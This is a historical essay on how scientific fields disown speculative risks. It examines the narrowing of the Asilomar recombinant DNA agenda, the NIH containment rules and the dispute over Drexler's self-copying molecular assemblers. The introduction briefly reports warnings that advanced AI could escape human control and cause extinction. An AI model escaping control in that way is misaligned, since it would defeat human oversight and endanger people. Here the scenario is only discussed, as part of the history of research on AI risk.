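# How scientific fields disown speculative risks to protect legitimacy and funding

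## What it means for a field to disown a speculative risk

Scientists sometimes warn that research in their own field or another could cause a catastrophe. The risk is speculative if the harm would come from a capability that does not yet exist or that nobody has shown to be dangerous. Leading members of the field may investigate such a risk, rebut it or ignore it. They disown it when they exclude the risk or its advocates by means other than answering the argument, at least partly to protect the field's standing or funding. Possible examples include recombinant DNA research in the 1970s, nanotechnology around 2000 and artificial intelligence since then.

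Biologists were the first to worry about recombinant DNA, which researchers make in the laboratory by joining genetic material from different organisms. In June 1971 Bob Pollack, who worked at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, was worried enough to call Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and ask why he planned to put DNA from SV40, a virus that could make hamster cells grow uncontrollably, into the bacterium *E. coli*. Berg dismissed the worry but dropped the experiment some months later, as the biologist and historian Cobb recounts in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (2025). In July 1974 Berg and several colleagues called for a voluntary halt to two kinds of experiment. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, these were giving bacteria new kinds of drug resistance and joining animal-virus genes to plasmids, small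 rings of DNA that bacteria carry. The field thus took up the danger of a laboratory accident but set aside deliberate misuse. A working group that included the microbiologist Richard Novick warned that the greatest hazard might lie in military applications. David Baltimore, opening the Asilomar conference of February 1975 for its organisers, called biological warfare a "very serious" issue but ruled it out of discussion.

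Nanotechnology is engineering at the scale of nanometres, or billionths of a metre. In the 1980s, the engineer Eric Drexler popularised the word for something narrower, which he later renamed molecular manufacturing. He meant building products by mechanically guiding reactive molecules into place. The proposed device for doing this is called a molecular assembler, and some versions could copy themselves. Drexler expected enormous benefits from assemblers, but in *Engines of Creation* (1986) he also warned that self-copying ones threatened life on Earth. In the worst case, known as grey goo, assemblers would run out of control and consume the living world. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry and a leading advocate of a national nanotechnology programme, rejected assemblers as physically impossible, most famously in the exchange of letters that Baum (2003) introduced in *Drexler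 and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*.

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that do things that people need intelligence to do. Its dominant branch is now machine learning, in which programs improve by training on data. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good proposed that machines able to design better machines would rapidly surpass human intelligence, which he called an intelligence explosion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky later warned that such machines could escape human control and cause human extinction. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the origins of AI safety to these two. AI safety is research on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm, including loss of human control. Established researchers mostly kept their distance, and a panel of the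 Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) expressed scepticism in 2009. As late as 2020, the preface to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* stated that its writers knew of no technical research agenda that discussed at length the prospect of AI threatening humanity's existence.

### What a field has to lose

Public grants are the most obvious thing a field stands to lose, and scientists had to fight for them. In 1874 the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley complained that no amount of skill in his subject could reliably be turned into "bread and cheese". *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983), by the sociologist Thomas Gieryn, contrasts that complaint with the situation a century later, when American taxpayers were giving universities about $1 billion a year for basic research. Legislators vote such money for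 fields they have heard good things about, so a field has reason to defend the reputation of its name. *Bounding an emerging technology* (Kaplan and Radin, 2011) argues that deciding whose research counts as nanotechnology has significant consequences for funding, legislation and public support. The sociologist Stine Grodal has shown that the definition of nanotechnology changed with the resources available. The communities that entered the field early first widened the definition and welcomed newcomers. Later, when their identity was under threat and resources were tighter, they narrowed it and policed who belonged.

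A field also stands to lose its freedom from regulation. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* describes a public that often took recombinant DNA for the beginning of human genetic engineering, and in 1975 the *New York Times* reported that this idea, once science fiction, had moved a long step toward reality. Scientists could expect politicians to read such reports too. Alexander Capron, who took part in Asilomar, recalled that the lawyers there had warned the researchers that if they did not take the lead, others would step in (Michigan Public, 2025). In *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (2025), Cobb writes that the scientists accepted rules of their own making because they feared that federal regulation would be harsher.

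A field also depends on attracting new researchers, as Tao and Varshney (2021) stress in *Insiders and Outsiders in Research on Machine Learning and Society*. Speculation can help or hurt recruitment. Smalley told Drexler that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had started his interest in nanotechnology, but he also feared what stories of runaway machines were doing to schoolchildren.

People without standing in a field have to find support elsewhere. In *California Dreamin'*, the historian McCray calls Drexler and similar figures "visioneers", a blend of visionary and engineer, because they backed their pictures of the future with detailed technical studies. Most of them worked outside the system that funds mainstream American science. Some preferred this because it let them avoid peer review. Others wanted federal money and the legitimacy it brought, failed to get either, and relied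 on support from venture capitalists, rich entrepreneurs, private foundations and curious citizens.

### Boundary-work

Philosophers had long looked for the property that separates science from everything else. Gieryn proposed studying how scientists draw that line themselves. In what he called boundary-work, scientists attribute selected characteristics to science's methods, values and practitioners to build a social boundary between science and "non-science". He identified three uses of boundary-work and gave a historical example of each.

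Scientists use boundary-work to expand their authority into areas that others control. John Tyndall, who lectured at the Royal Institution in Victorian London, changed his description of science depending on whom he was competing with for public esteem. He described it as empirical and practically useful when the rivals were the clergy, and as theoretical, disinterested and valuable as culture when they were engineers, whose inventions many Britons believed had not depended on scientific research.

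A second use is to expel competitors from within the field. Gieryn called this "monopolization"; Tao and Varshney, applying the idea to machine learning, call it "expulsion". Gieryn's example is phrenology, whose followers claimed to read character from the bumps on a skull. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, its chief advocate, George Combe, presented it as a science like any other, but the city's anatomists disagreed. Combe failed to get the university's chair of logic, the Edinburgh School of Arts kept phrenologists out of its lecture halls, and the Royal Society of Edinburgh rarely admitted their questions.

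Boundary-work also protects autonomy. In 1982 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences considered whether open publication was helping the Soviet military. It distinguished basic university research, which produces knowledge, from the applications that other people make of it, and concluded that the leak came almost entirely from the applications. The government, it argued, should therefore leave university research alone. In the same report, the panel asked for more money because basic research, it argued, underpins military technology. The panel thus counted technological results as part of science when it was asking for support but not when it was resisting control.

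Expulsion is the use that most resembles disowning, because it requires someone to expel. Protecting autonomy can have the same effect. A biologist who says that weapons are a matter for governments excludes the subject from discussion without calling anyone a crank.

Gieryn did not think these scientists were lying. Science is both pure and applied, and interest only guides which true description they offer on a given day. People with less power use the technique too. Combe made room for phrenology by offering a rival picture of science as open to confirmation by anyone who cared to look. Kaplan and Radin find boundary-work by both Drexler and Smalley, and by the trade press, which helped reduce many uncertainties to two opposed positions. In AI, people within the safety field itself now argue over where to draw the line. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) finds that a conception centred on catastrophe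 is as old as the phrase "AI safety", while *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) objects that treating existential risk as the field's defining concern is unwelcome to people who work on safe systems but do not share that outlook.

### Disowning and refuting

Refuting a warning means giving reasons that bear on whether the harm could happen. William Hamilton, a philosopher and critic of Combe, did this when he tested the phrenological claim that the cerebellum governs sexual activity and is larger in men. His measurements showed the opposite difference in size. Locking phrenologists out of a lecture hall, by contrast, provides no evidence about the cerebellum.

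The same dispute, or the same person, can combine scientific objections with worry about a field's public support. Smalley had serious chemical objections to assemblers, and Baum reported that Smalley's objections also "go beyond the scientific", because Smalley believed that talk of danger threatened public support for nanotechnology. That worry does not make his chemical objections wrong, and anyone defending assemblers still has to answer them.

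People often respond to a speculative risk by questioning the credentials of whoever raised it instead of answering the argument. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) cites many news reports, including one in which Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, advised people to ignore Elon Musk's fears about AI because Musk was not a computer scientist. Expertise is a reasonable guide to whom to believe when one cannot check an argument oneself, but it does not settle whether the argument is right. According to another of the cited reports, from May 2023, Schmidt himself called AI an existential risk.

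### Three tests

Three questions help distinguish disowning from ordinary disagreement. Did members of the field exclude the warning rather than answer it? Is there evidence that money or standing was part of their motive? Did they keep using the same speculation when promising benefits?

Evidence that a field has excluded a risk comes from its agendas, invitation lists and programme definitions, which have to be read alongside the technical literature where an answer would have appeared. Silence alone proves little, because it can have other causes. At a summer school in Sicily in 1971, Berg asked Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, what he thought of the SV40 experiment and got no reply. Cobb attributes this to Crick's preoccupation with a new theory of chromosomes and his dislike of political questions, and adds that most molecular biologists took no part in the debate.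 A meeting may also pass over a subject because another body seems to be dealing with it, as the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 seemed to be doing with bioweapons. Similarly, the gap that *ARCHES* found in AI research agendas shows that the topic was missing but not why.

The best evidence of motive is what the people who did the excluding said at the time. Testimony from the people they excluded is weaker. Drexler (2004), in *Nanotechnology*, charged that the leaders of a "funding coalition" had narrowed the field to shut out his version of it, partly for fear that public concern about its dangers would interfere with research funding. He had every reason to see it that way, so the charge would be weak on its own, but Baum, writing for the chemists' own news magazine, lends it some support. Evidence that someone close to the decision stood to profit is weaker still. Shortly before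 Asilomar, Berg learned that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco had secretly sought a patent on a key technique. By Cobb's account he was horrified, which is hard to square with the idea that he was guarding the profits.

The question about promised benefits reveals an inconsistency that the other two miss. Sparrow (2007), in *Revolutionary and Familiar, Inevitable and Precarious*, collected statements by nanotechnology enthusiasts and found that they described the field in two incompatible ways. They called it the next industrial revolution when discussing benefits, but when somebody raised a fear, they said it was familiar and already present in car tyres and Roman glass. Van Lente, Coenen and colleagues, in *Expansions of Nanotechnology*, describe the same habit as a "dual repertoire". Sparrow's collection includes written testimony to Congress in which Smalley quoted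 with approval a forecast that nanotechnology would matter at least as much as microelectronics, medical imaging, computer-aided engineering and man-made polymers combined.

But this test is easy to misapply. Smalley could consistently believe that carbon nanotubes would transform industry and that assemblers were impossible. The inconsistency is damaging only when the promise and the danger depend on the same capability. An essay in The New Atlantis claimed that something like this was happening in Washington, where politicians supposedly thought they were funding molecular manufacturing while mainstream researchers had more modest aims. Sparrow allows that careful speakers can reconcile the two stories, and he notes that critics of nanotechnology are tempted to switch between them in the opposite direction.

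### Four means of exclusion

The people who run a field have several ways to keep a risk out of it. Organisers can limit a meeting or a set of rules to one hazard and leave a larger one unexamined. A prominent scientist can declare that the feared machine could never exist. Officials can define the funded programme to exclude the research behind the warning. Respected experts can reassure the public that specialists have considered the matter and see little cause for alarm.

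### Two traps for the historian

Hindsight distorts the record in both directions. The Soviet Union had begun a secret programme to make weapons with recombinant DNA even before Asilomar, and a reader who knows this will find Baltimore's ruling reckless. Any judgement of what he should have done has to take the programme's secrecy into account. Drexler's 1986 warning looks sillier now than it had to then, because no assembler has caused the destruction he described. McCray recommends judging such people in the context of their time, not by how far they succeeded.

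Exclusion is also weak evidence that a warning was correct. It looks like stronger evidence because people remember the heretics who turned out to be right. Combe compared himself to Galileo, Harvey and Newton, whose truths the experts had at first denied. Edinburgh did not give him the chair. The experts treated him roughly, and some of their reasons had to do with their own positions. A few ideas from phrenology entered physiological psychology, though Combe had no part in that. But he was wrong that the shape of a skull reveals a person's character.

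## How recombinant DNA researchers narrowed the risk agenda

In June 1971, Janet Mertz, a graduate student who had joined Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford six months earlier, described a planned experiment at a summer course that Bob Pollack was teaching at Cold Spring Harbor. She planned to splice genes from the virus SV40 into a plasmid and put the plasmid into *E. coli*. The bacteria would copy the viral genes as they divided, giving Berg's group enough material to study how the virus causes tumours. Pollack was alarmed. He objected that *E. coli* lives in the human gut, so an escaped strain carrying tumour genes might settle in people and spread. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, dates Pollack's call to Berg to 28 June and records that Pollack later spoke of a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Donald Fredrickson knew the controversy well because he directed the National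 Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, from 1975 to 1981.

Mertz also worried about what people might deliberately do with such techniques. She had taken a course as an undergraduate at MIT with the biologist Ethan Signer, who discussed the medical, eugenic and military uses of gene manipulation. She told Pollack's class that her laboratory was "almost on the verge of genetic engineering", and in 1977 she recalled having more or less shared the radical view that scientists should not develop it. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* reports that both worries led her to abandon the project. In 1972 she helped to find an easy way of joining DNA from different sources and used it to make the molecules she had planned. She then sterilised them instead of putting them into bacteria, giving up a good chance to be the first person to clone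 a gene.

After consulting colleagues, Berg postponed the experiment, and in January 1973 he brought about 100 scientists to the Asilomar conference centre in California to discuss the hazards of tumour viruses. They found no evidence that any known virus had caused a human cancer. Several million people had received polio vaccine contaminated with SV40, and the available data showed no change in their cancer rates. The participants also worried about the cost of precautions. Francis Black of Yale said that safety measures would reduce the number of grants, and that five or ten deaths might be acceptable given the lives that cancer research could save. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, replied that those who died could easily be people who had no part in the research. Scientists were thus openly worrying about funding two years before the better-known Asilomar conference,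 though their concern was the cost of safety, not which risks to discuss.

The alarm spread once the technique became easy. In June 1973 Herbert Boyer, of the University of California, San Francisco, told a conference in New Hampshire that he and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had joined two plasmids carrying resistance to different antibiotics. Somebody called out that scientists could now combine any DNA. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences for a committee, and the Academy turned to Berg. He and six colleagues met at MIT on 17 April 1974, and three months later they published the letter asking the world's scientists to put off two kinds of experiment. They also urged caution about joining animal DNA to bacterial DNA, asked NIH to draw up guidelines and proposed an international meeting. All these requests concerned whether the new organisms would be dangerous if they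 escaped, rather than the purposes for which people might make them.

### What the organisers left out at Asilomar

Berg and his fellow organisers planned the February 1975 conference as a meeting of the scientists involved. Berg drew up the final list of about 150 people, 90 of them American. The organisers also invited 16 journalists, who agreed to file nothing until the meeting ended. Three working groups prepared reports, one on plasmids and bacterial viruses, one on animal viruses, and one on DNA from higher organisms. Donald Brown, who led the group on higher organisms, asked Signer about the risks. Signer offered to talk about eugenics and about who should control the direction of research, and the organisers did not invite him. Berg did invite another critic, Jonathan Beckwith, a Harvard geneticist who had warned publicly about the misuse of genetics since 1969, but Beckwith did not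 come.

On the opening morning, Baltimore excluded human genetic engineering and military uses from the agenda. He left out human genetic engineering because it involved values and politics that could obscure the technical discussion of hazards.

To the conference organisers, biological weapons seemed to be someone else's responsibility. The Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1972, took effect in March 1975, a month after the conference. It prohibited states from developing or stockpiling biological weapons but provided for no inspections. Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, describes fears of deliberate misuse as prominent in the 1950s and 1960s but fading by the early 1970s, when the superpowers were making progress on such agreements. Baltimore later said that the organisers had believed "somewhat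 naively" in a treaty that everyone observed. Jacobsen (2026), in *Read an excerpt from Annie Jacobsen’s Biological War*, quotes him alongside Berg, who said that they had focused on the science and had not discussed biological warfare, which she thinks they should have done.

The organisers were right about the law. The National Institutes of Health's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) quotes a July 1975 letter in which the general counsel of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency told Baltimore that the Convention did cover weapons made with recombinant DNA. But Baltimore received this answer more than four months after he had ruled the subject out, and it dealt only with what the treaty prohibited. The biologists had no means of checking whether governments were obeying the treaty.

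Five Soviet scientists attended Asilomar. On the last day the chemist A. A. Bayev, speaking for the delegation, told the conference that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. Fredrickson writes that Bayev's remarks gave a wistful impression that molecular biology was lagging in the Soviet Union. According to Cobb, the delegates were involved in the secret Soviet weapons programme. Nothing suggests that the organisers knew. The delegates' involvement complicates the argument that Asilomar should have debated weapons, since some participants would have had good reason to mislead the others. Governments could still have learned from a debate what the technique might make possible.

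### The undisclosed patent

Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, naming Cohen and Boyer as inventors. Four months earlier, both had signed the letter calling for the moratorium. Niels Reimers, who ran Stanford's licensing office, proposed the patent after reading in the *New York Times* that bacteria might one day manufacture insulin. Cohen hesitated, but Reimers persuaded him that universities should not leave the profits of basic research to industry.

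In January 1975 John Morrow, a student in Berg's laboratory who had collaborated with Cohen and Boyer, wrote to Berg about the patent application. Morrow had refused to sign away his claim to the invention, and asked how anyone could patent work that NIH had largely paid for. By 10 February Reimers had told a Stanford administrator about a discussion in Berg's office. The biochemists worried about how it would look for Stanford to file a patent while telling other scientists to go slowly. They considered giving the invention to an outside foundation, abandoning the application or going ahead with it. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* adds that Berg feared publicity would derail the discussion of safety. At the conference Robert Helling, another collaborator whom the application left out, asked Cohen about it, but Cohen refused to discuss it, and most participants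 never heard of the application.

Cobb thinks disclosure would have made the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves look like a way to get rich quickly. That is plausible, and it means Berg's silence protected the meeting's reputation, but it does not show that money shaped the agenda. Cohen, who was named in the application, said he would not profit personally, and he voted against the organisers' final statement because he had not seen its wording. A commercial motive would also have been a better reason to resist limits on experiments than to avoid talking about weapons.

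There is more evidence that the scientists feared outside control. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate in genetics, protested at the meeting that strict recommendations might become legislation. On Wednesday evening the lawyer Roger Dworkin described how injured workers might sue, and suggested that the secretary of labour might gain authority over the research. Fredrickson writes that the scientists reacted by resolving to close ranks. They voted the next morning, so the lawyers may well have helped them agree. But the lawyers cannot explain the exclusions, because Baltimore had already announced those on Monday.

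*spineless again*, a newsletter from the campaign group Biosafety Now, quotes the historian Susan Wright as calling the conference "an inherently political event". She argues that its purpose was to support an earlier decision that NIH would develop voluntary controls, and that Berg and the others therefore had to leave out future military, industrial and medical uses. The dates support part of this. NIH had set up its advisory committee in October 1974, and the committee first met the day after the conference, when it adopted the conference statement as interim rules. Wright's claim that this plan required the exclusions is an inference.

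The organisers handled promised benefits better. Baltimore had told the *New York Times* reporter about the experiment that led to the article on insulin, and Lederberg had predicted that gene cloning might transform the pharmaceutical industry. But at Asilomar the organisers asked the working groups to say little about benefits, and Baltimore told the participants that hazards mattered more. On this evidence, Asilomar is only a partial case of disowning. The organisers set aside two risks without answering them, and they wanted to keep control of their own research, but no known statement of theirs from the time connects that wish to their decision to set the risks aside.

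### Containment as a decision rule

The scientists addressed the risk they did take up through containment, the use of physical barriers and weakened host organisms meant to keep engineered microbes from escaping or surviving. Researchers already used physical barriers in work on dangerous diseases. The idea of weakening the organism gained support at the conference, where the molecular biologist Sydney Brenner led a session on designing bacteria and viruses that could not live outside a laboratory. He had warned beforehand that in this field "accidents are self-replicating and could also be contagious".

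NIH turned the conference's proposals into detailed guidelines, which it issued on 23 June 1976. Maxine Singer, who had helped organise Asilomar, explains them in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (1977). NIH banned some experiments outright, including those that used DNA from the more dangerous disease organisms, deliberately cloned the genes for powerful toxins such as botulinum, or released engineered organisms into the environment. For all other experiments, researchers estimated the hazard and applied the safeguards NIH had assigned to that level. Since the hazards were guesses, NIH began with strict safeguards and promised to review them every year.

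Nobody could calculate the probability that a given bacterium would make someone ill, so the committee relied on indirect signs, such as whether the source of the DNA produced toxins, how thoroughly the researchers had purified the DNA, and whether the host could survive in nature. The committee also considered how closely the source was related to humans. It ranked monkey DNA as more dangerous than DNA from simpler creatures because monkey DNA was more likely to carry viruses that infect people.

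The NIH guidelines gave each permitted experiment with *E. coli* two ratings. The physical rating ran from P1, an ordinary laboratory with open benches, to P4, an isolated facility with airlocks, showers and filtered exhaust air. The biological rating ran from EK1 to EK3. EK1 meant K12, a strain of *E. coli* that had been grown in laboratories for decades and did not usually colonize the human bowel. EK2 meant a version researchers had weakened further and tested in the laboratory, and EK3 meant an EK2 version that had also passed tests in animals. A host and its plasmid or virus qualified as EK2 only if the foreign DNA survived outside special laboratory conditions at a rate of no more than 1 in 100 million. NIH still applied that limit decades later, in Appendix I of the guidelines.

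Suppose that a researcher working at EK2 spills a culture of 10 billion bacteria, which is roughly 10 millilitres of a dense one. The expected number in which the foreign DNA survives is at most

10,000,000,000 × 1/100,000,000 = 100.

If the physical barriers let one in a thousand of these survivors out of the room, an average of one bacterium would escape for every ten spills. The spill size and leak rate are only illustrations, since NIH fixed neither. But the calculation shows why the guidelines always combined a physical containment level with a biological one, and why volume mattered. Ten litres of the same culture would contain about 10 trillion bacteria and leave up to 100,000 survivors before physical barriers were taken into account. NIH set ten litres as the limit for cultures known to make harmful products.

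The multiplication is valid only if the two barriers fail independently. One careless researcher might defeat both by picking up the wrong strain and leaving the safety cabinet open. Surviving bacteria can also reproduce. NIH expected foreign genes to slow the growth of most bacteria. It calculated that a strain that initially made up 90 per cent of a population but grew 10 per cent more slowly than its natural competitor would dwindle to one in a million within 207 generations, or about eight days if a generation took an hour. But a gene for antibiotic resistance could help a strain outgrow its competitors in a patient taking that antibiotic.

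All of this concerns accidents. Someone who wanted a weapon would choose a hardy organism and release it deliberately, so limits on the survival of laboratory strains would not stop them. NIH's impact statement gave deliberate misuse a single paragraph, which called discussion of it "hypothetical and difficult" and then quoted the letter about the Convention. The statement recommended that altering human heredity be discussed broadly in a variety of forums. NIH had noticed both subjects that Baltimore excluded, but its rules did not deal with either.

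### From strict rules to relaxed ones, 1976 to 1982

On the day NIH issued the guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing about Harvard's planned P3 laboratory. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, was hostile to the project, and in July the council asked for a three-month halt to all P3 and P4 work in the city. It then appointed a review board of local residents, none of them a recombinant DNA researcher. After months of testimony, the board recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some extra safeguards, and the council wrote these terms into law in February 1977.

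Other members of the public wanted to discuss the subjects that Asilomar had left out. In March 1977 protesters led by the activist Jeremy Rifkin disrupted a National Academy of Sciences forum with chants of "we will not be cloned". A coalition of environmentalists and eminent scientists argued that NIH's rules did not bind private companies, and carried a sign demanding public debate before private profit. In Congress, Senator Edward Kennedy and Representative Paul Rogers sponsored the leading bills to regulate the research, and Kennedy's would have created a national commission to do so.

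Many molecular biologists campaigned against the bills, and Cohen was heavily involved. He also defended the patent as a safety measure, saying that Stanford would make industrial licensees follow the NIH guidelines. In 1977 reporters heard a rumour that a university laboratory in California had broken the guidelines. Axel Ullrich, of the University of California, San Francisco, had used a plasmid before NIH certified it because he had mistaken an earlier approval for permission. His group was racing to clone the insulin gene. The breach caused no known harm, but it showed that commercial and scientific competition could weaken containment.

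The most important scientific reassessment came in June 1977, when NIH convened specialists in infectious disease and gut bacteria in Falmouth, Massachusetts. They concluded that inserting foreign DNA would not turn *E. coli* K12 into a cause of epidemics. Making a bacterium dangerous takes more than one harmful gene, because the bacterium has to survive the stomach, establish itself in the gut, cause disease and spread to other people, and K12 was bad at most of this.

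Some of the evidence dated from Asilomar two years earlier, where the British bacteriologists Ephraim Anderson and William Smith had presented experiments which suggested that K12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. Novick's working group had also considered the strain's weakness, but Fredrickson writes that the debate moved too fast for the participants to absorb the point. The narrow invitation list was partly responsible. When Anderson asked the members of Novick's panel to raise their hands if they had handled organisms capable of causing epidemics, they admitted that they had too little experience. If more infectious disease specialists had attended, the participants might have worried less about accidents from the beginning.

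Berg publicly changed his mind in a letter of 17 October 1977 opposing one of the House bills. He wrote that the available evidence no longer supported his fear that the research would spread dangerous new organisms. He cited nearly unanimous agreement among specialists that foreign DNA could not make the weakened K12 strain infectious, and the even weaker strains that had since become available. Both were reasons to think the hazard was smaller. He also argued that the bill would inhibit research and delay its medical benefits, but this objection to regulation would have been just as true if the bacteria had been deadly.

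Scientists also pointed to their safety record. By late 1977 they had completed more than 250 studies with recombinant DNA and had seen no sign of harm. This was good evidence against a common danger but not against a rare one. If one study in a hundred caused visible harm, the chance of seeing none in 250 studies would be about 8 per cent. If the rate were one in a thousand, the chance would be about 78 per cent. The evidence was also limited because the studies had taken place under containment and a cancer might take decades to appear.

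A direct test of Pollack's original worry took longer. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, virologists at NIH, put DNA from polyoma, a virus that infects mice and causes tumours in some rodents, into *E. coli* K12, then fed the bacteria to mice or injected the mice with them. They and their colleagues reported in 1979 that the mice did not become infected. Some constructs containing two linked copies of the viral DNA did cause infection when injected without the bacteria, but far less readily than the virus itself. The experiment supported the view that cloning a tumour virus in K12 was safer than working with the virus directly, although it tested only one virus in one kind of host. The results came after Berg had changed his mind and the bills had failed, so they could not have caused either.

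NIH first relaxed the guidelines substantially at the end of 1978 and went much further in the early 1980s. In his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who sat on the NIH committee, blames the slow start partly on the guidelines' lack of a clear procedure for revision. In 1980 and 1981, some of Asilomar's organisers supported proposals to make the rules voluntary and abolish the committee they had once asked for. Fredrickson kept the committee but loosened the rules. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) reports that by 1982 the other federal agencies that supported such research had adopted the guidelines and most companies had chosen to follow them.

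Lobbying and evidence both favored lighter regulation in these years, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. The lobbying probably mattered more in Congress, where the bills failed before the polyoma results appeared. The evidence matters more for judging whether the guidelines deserved to be relaxed. The conclusion reached at Falmouth came from people with relevant expertise, many of whom had no recombinant DNA research of their own to protect, and later experience was consistent with it. The field did eventually answer Pollack's warning, at least for K12. It had published the warning, stopped work for several months, and argued about the answer for years, so it had not disowned that risk.

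### The dispute over the narrow agenda

On the third day of the conference, the participants received an open letter from Science for the People, a group of politically radical scientists. The nine signatories, who included Signer and Beckwith, were geneticists and molecular biologists themselves, so nobody could have dismissed them as ignorant of the science. They did not trust molecular biologists to regulate the technology alone, and wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had more say. The participants did not formally discuss the letter.

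The sociologist Sheldon Krimsky later criticised how the organisers of Asilomar had chosen participants, set the limits of discussion and handled dissent. He suggested inviting nominations from public health bodies and seeking advice from environmental and workers' organisations. The historian Charles Weiner thought the scientists had treated a social question as a technical one. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) argues that Asilomar's lasting legacy is an approach in which scientists regulate themselves to secure public trust. In his view, this protects their autonomy for a while but eventually produces "reactive distrust".

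The protests of 1976 and 1977 fit Hurlbut's account but only weakly support it. The moratorium had shown the public that leading biologists were frightened of their own experiments, and that alone could have caused alarm, whatever the conference's agenda. Walters concludes the opposite, that raising safety questions before anyone had been harmed increased public confidence in scientists. Neither can show what the public would have thought after a different conference.

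The best argument for the organisers' narrow agenda is that they barely got agreement even on that. On the last morning they had until noon to win approval for a statement they had spent the night writing. Participants fought over definitions of hazard, and one shouted that the organisers had "prostituted" his working group's report. Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted to end the moratorium without strict categories, and heckled that nobody could even measure the risks. When Berg called for a show of hands, only four or five people opposed the statement. Adding eugenics and germ warfare to the agenda would probably have made agreement harder. Even Krimsky conceded that the organisers might have lost control of the issues if the process had been more open.

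In February 2025 about 300 people met at Asilomar for the conference's fiftieth anniversary, to discuss a much wider range of subjects than in 1975, including biological weapons, artificial intelligence and the ownership of biotechnology. Cobb, who took part, reports that they soon gave up on adopting even one position document for each theme. Instead they published 27 separate "entreaties", each of which needed the support of only a tenth of the participants. The comparison with 1975 is imperfect, because nobody in 2025 was waiting for the meeting to decide whether experiments could restart, but it suggests that a broad agenda makes a single decision harder to reach. The participants also hardly discussed research that makes viruses more dangerous, although the organisers had specifically raised it, which shows that a subject can disappear without anyone banning it.

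This defence justifies keeping weapons and human genetic engineering out of the vote on laboratory safety, but it does not explain why they had to be excluded from the whole meeting. Nor does it explain why the organisers did not propose another meeting on them, as their 1974 letter had done for accidents. Asilomar's success made this omission more important, because other fields came to treat the conference as a model. AI researchers chose the same site in 2009 to discuss the long-term risks of their work.

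Defenders also point out that the feared accidents have not happened. In *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, Talbot still described the risks as hypothetical after several years of experience. Fredrickson thinks a fair judgement of Asilomar must ignore both the absence of disasters and the later benefits, since the participants could not have known about either. Walters accepts that recombinant DNA turned out to pose no unique danger, but argues that the caution was reasonable at the time and delayed the research by two or three years at most. Grace (2015) adds in *The Asilomar Conference* that the physical safety measures were still worth having, because many newcomers to the field had little training in handling dangerous microbes.

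The lack of accidents is not evidence that the participants were right to leave out weapons, which were a different risk. The Soviet programme also does not prove that discussing weapons at Asilomar would have prevented anything, or that recombinant DNA made biological weapons much worse. Grace reports that Baltimore, looking back, still considered natural organisms more promising as weapons than artificial ones. He may have been right, but the participants had no such assessment in 1975 when they left the subject to a treaty. Biologists and governments returned to the problem of deliberate misuse only decades later.

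## The claim that molecular assemblers are impossible

The biologists at Asilomar were arguing about organisms they already knew how to make. Nobody has built a molecular assembler, so the argument over nanotechnology was about whether one could exist. If Smalley was right that it could not, nobody had a reason to worry about grey goo or to fund Drexler's version of the field.

### From a robot arm to a factory

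Chemists usually mix huge numbers of molecules in a liquid and let random motion bring them together. In 1981 Drexler proposed using a machine instead. It would hold a reactive molecule, move it to a chosen spot on the object being built and press it into place, so that a bond formed only there. This is called mechanosynthesis, and the rest of molecular manufacturing depends on it.

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reprints the passage of Drexler's *Engines of Creation* that describes an assembler. It looks like a box with a stubby robot arm a hundred atoms long. A device behind the box reads instructions from a tape, and conveyors bring in molecules for fuel and for building material, which the arm adds to the product. Drexler assumed a rate of a million atoms per second, which he thought was cautious because a fast enzyme handles almost a million molecules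 per second, and an arm fifty million times shorter than a human one could move back and forth about fifty million times as fast.

To copy itself, the machine would also need several more arms, equipment for processing chemicals and a simple computer. Drexler put the total at less than 150 million atoms and then assumed a billion, to leave a margin for error. At a million atoms per second, a copy would take 1,000 seconds, or just under 17 minutes. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, enough time for 36 rounds of copying. A single machine working alone would have made 36 copies by then. If every copy also made copies, the number of machines would double each round and reach

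2^36 = 68,719,476,736.

A billion carbon atoms weigh about 20 million-billionths of a gram, so 69 billion machines of a billion atoms each would weigh about 1.4 milligrams in total. But after roughly 18 hours of doubling, the machines would weigh a ton, which agrees with Drexler's statement that this would take less than a day.

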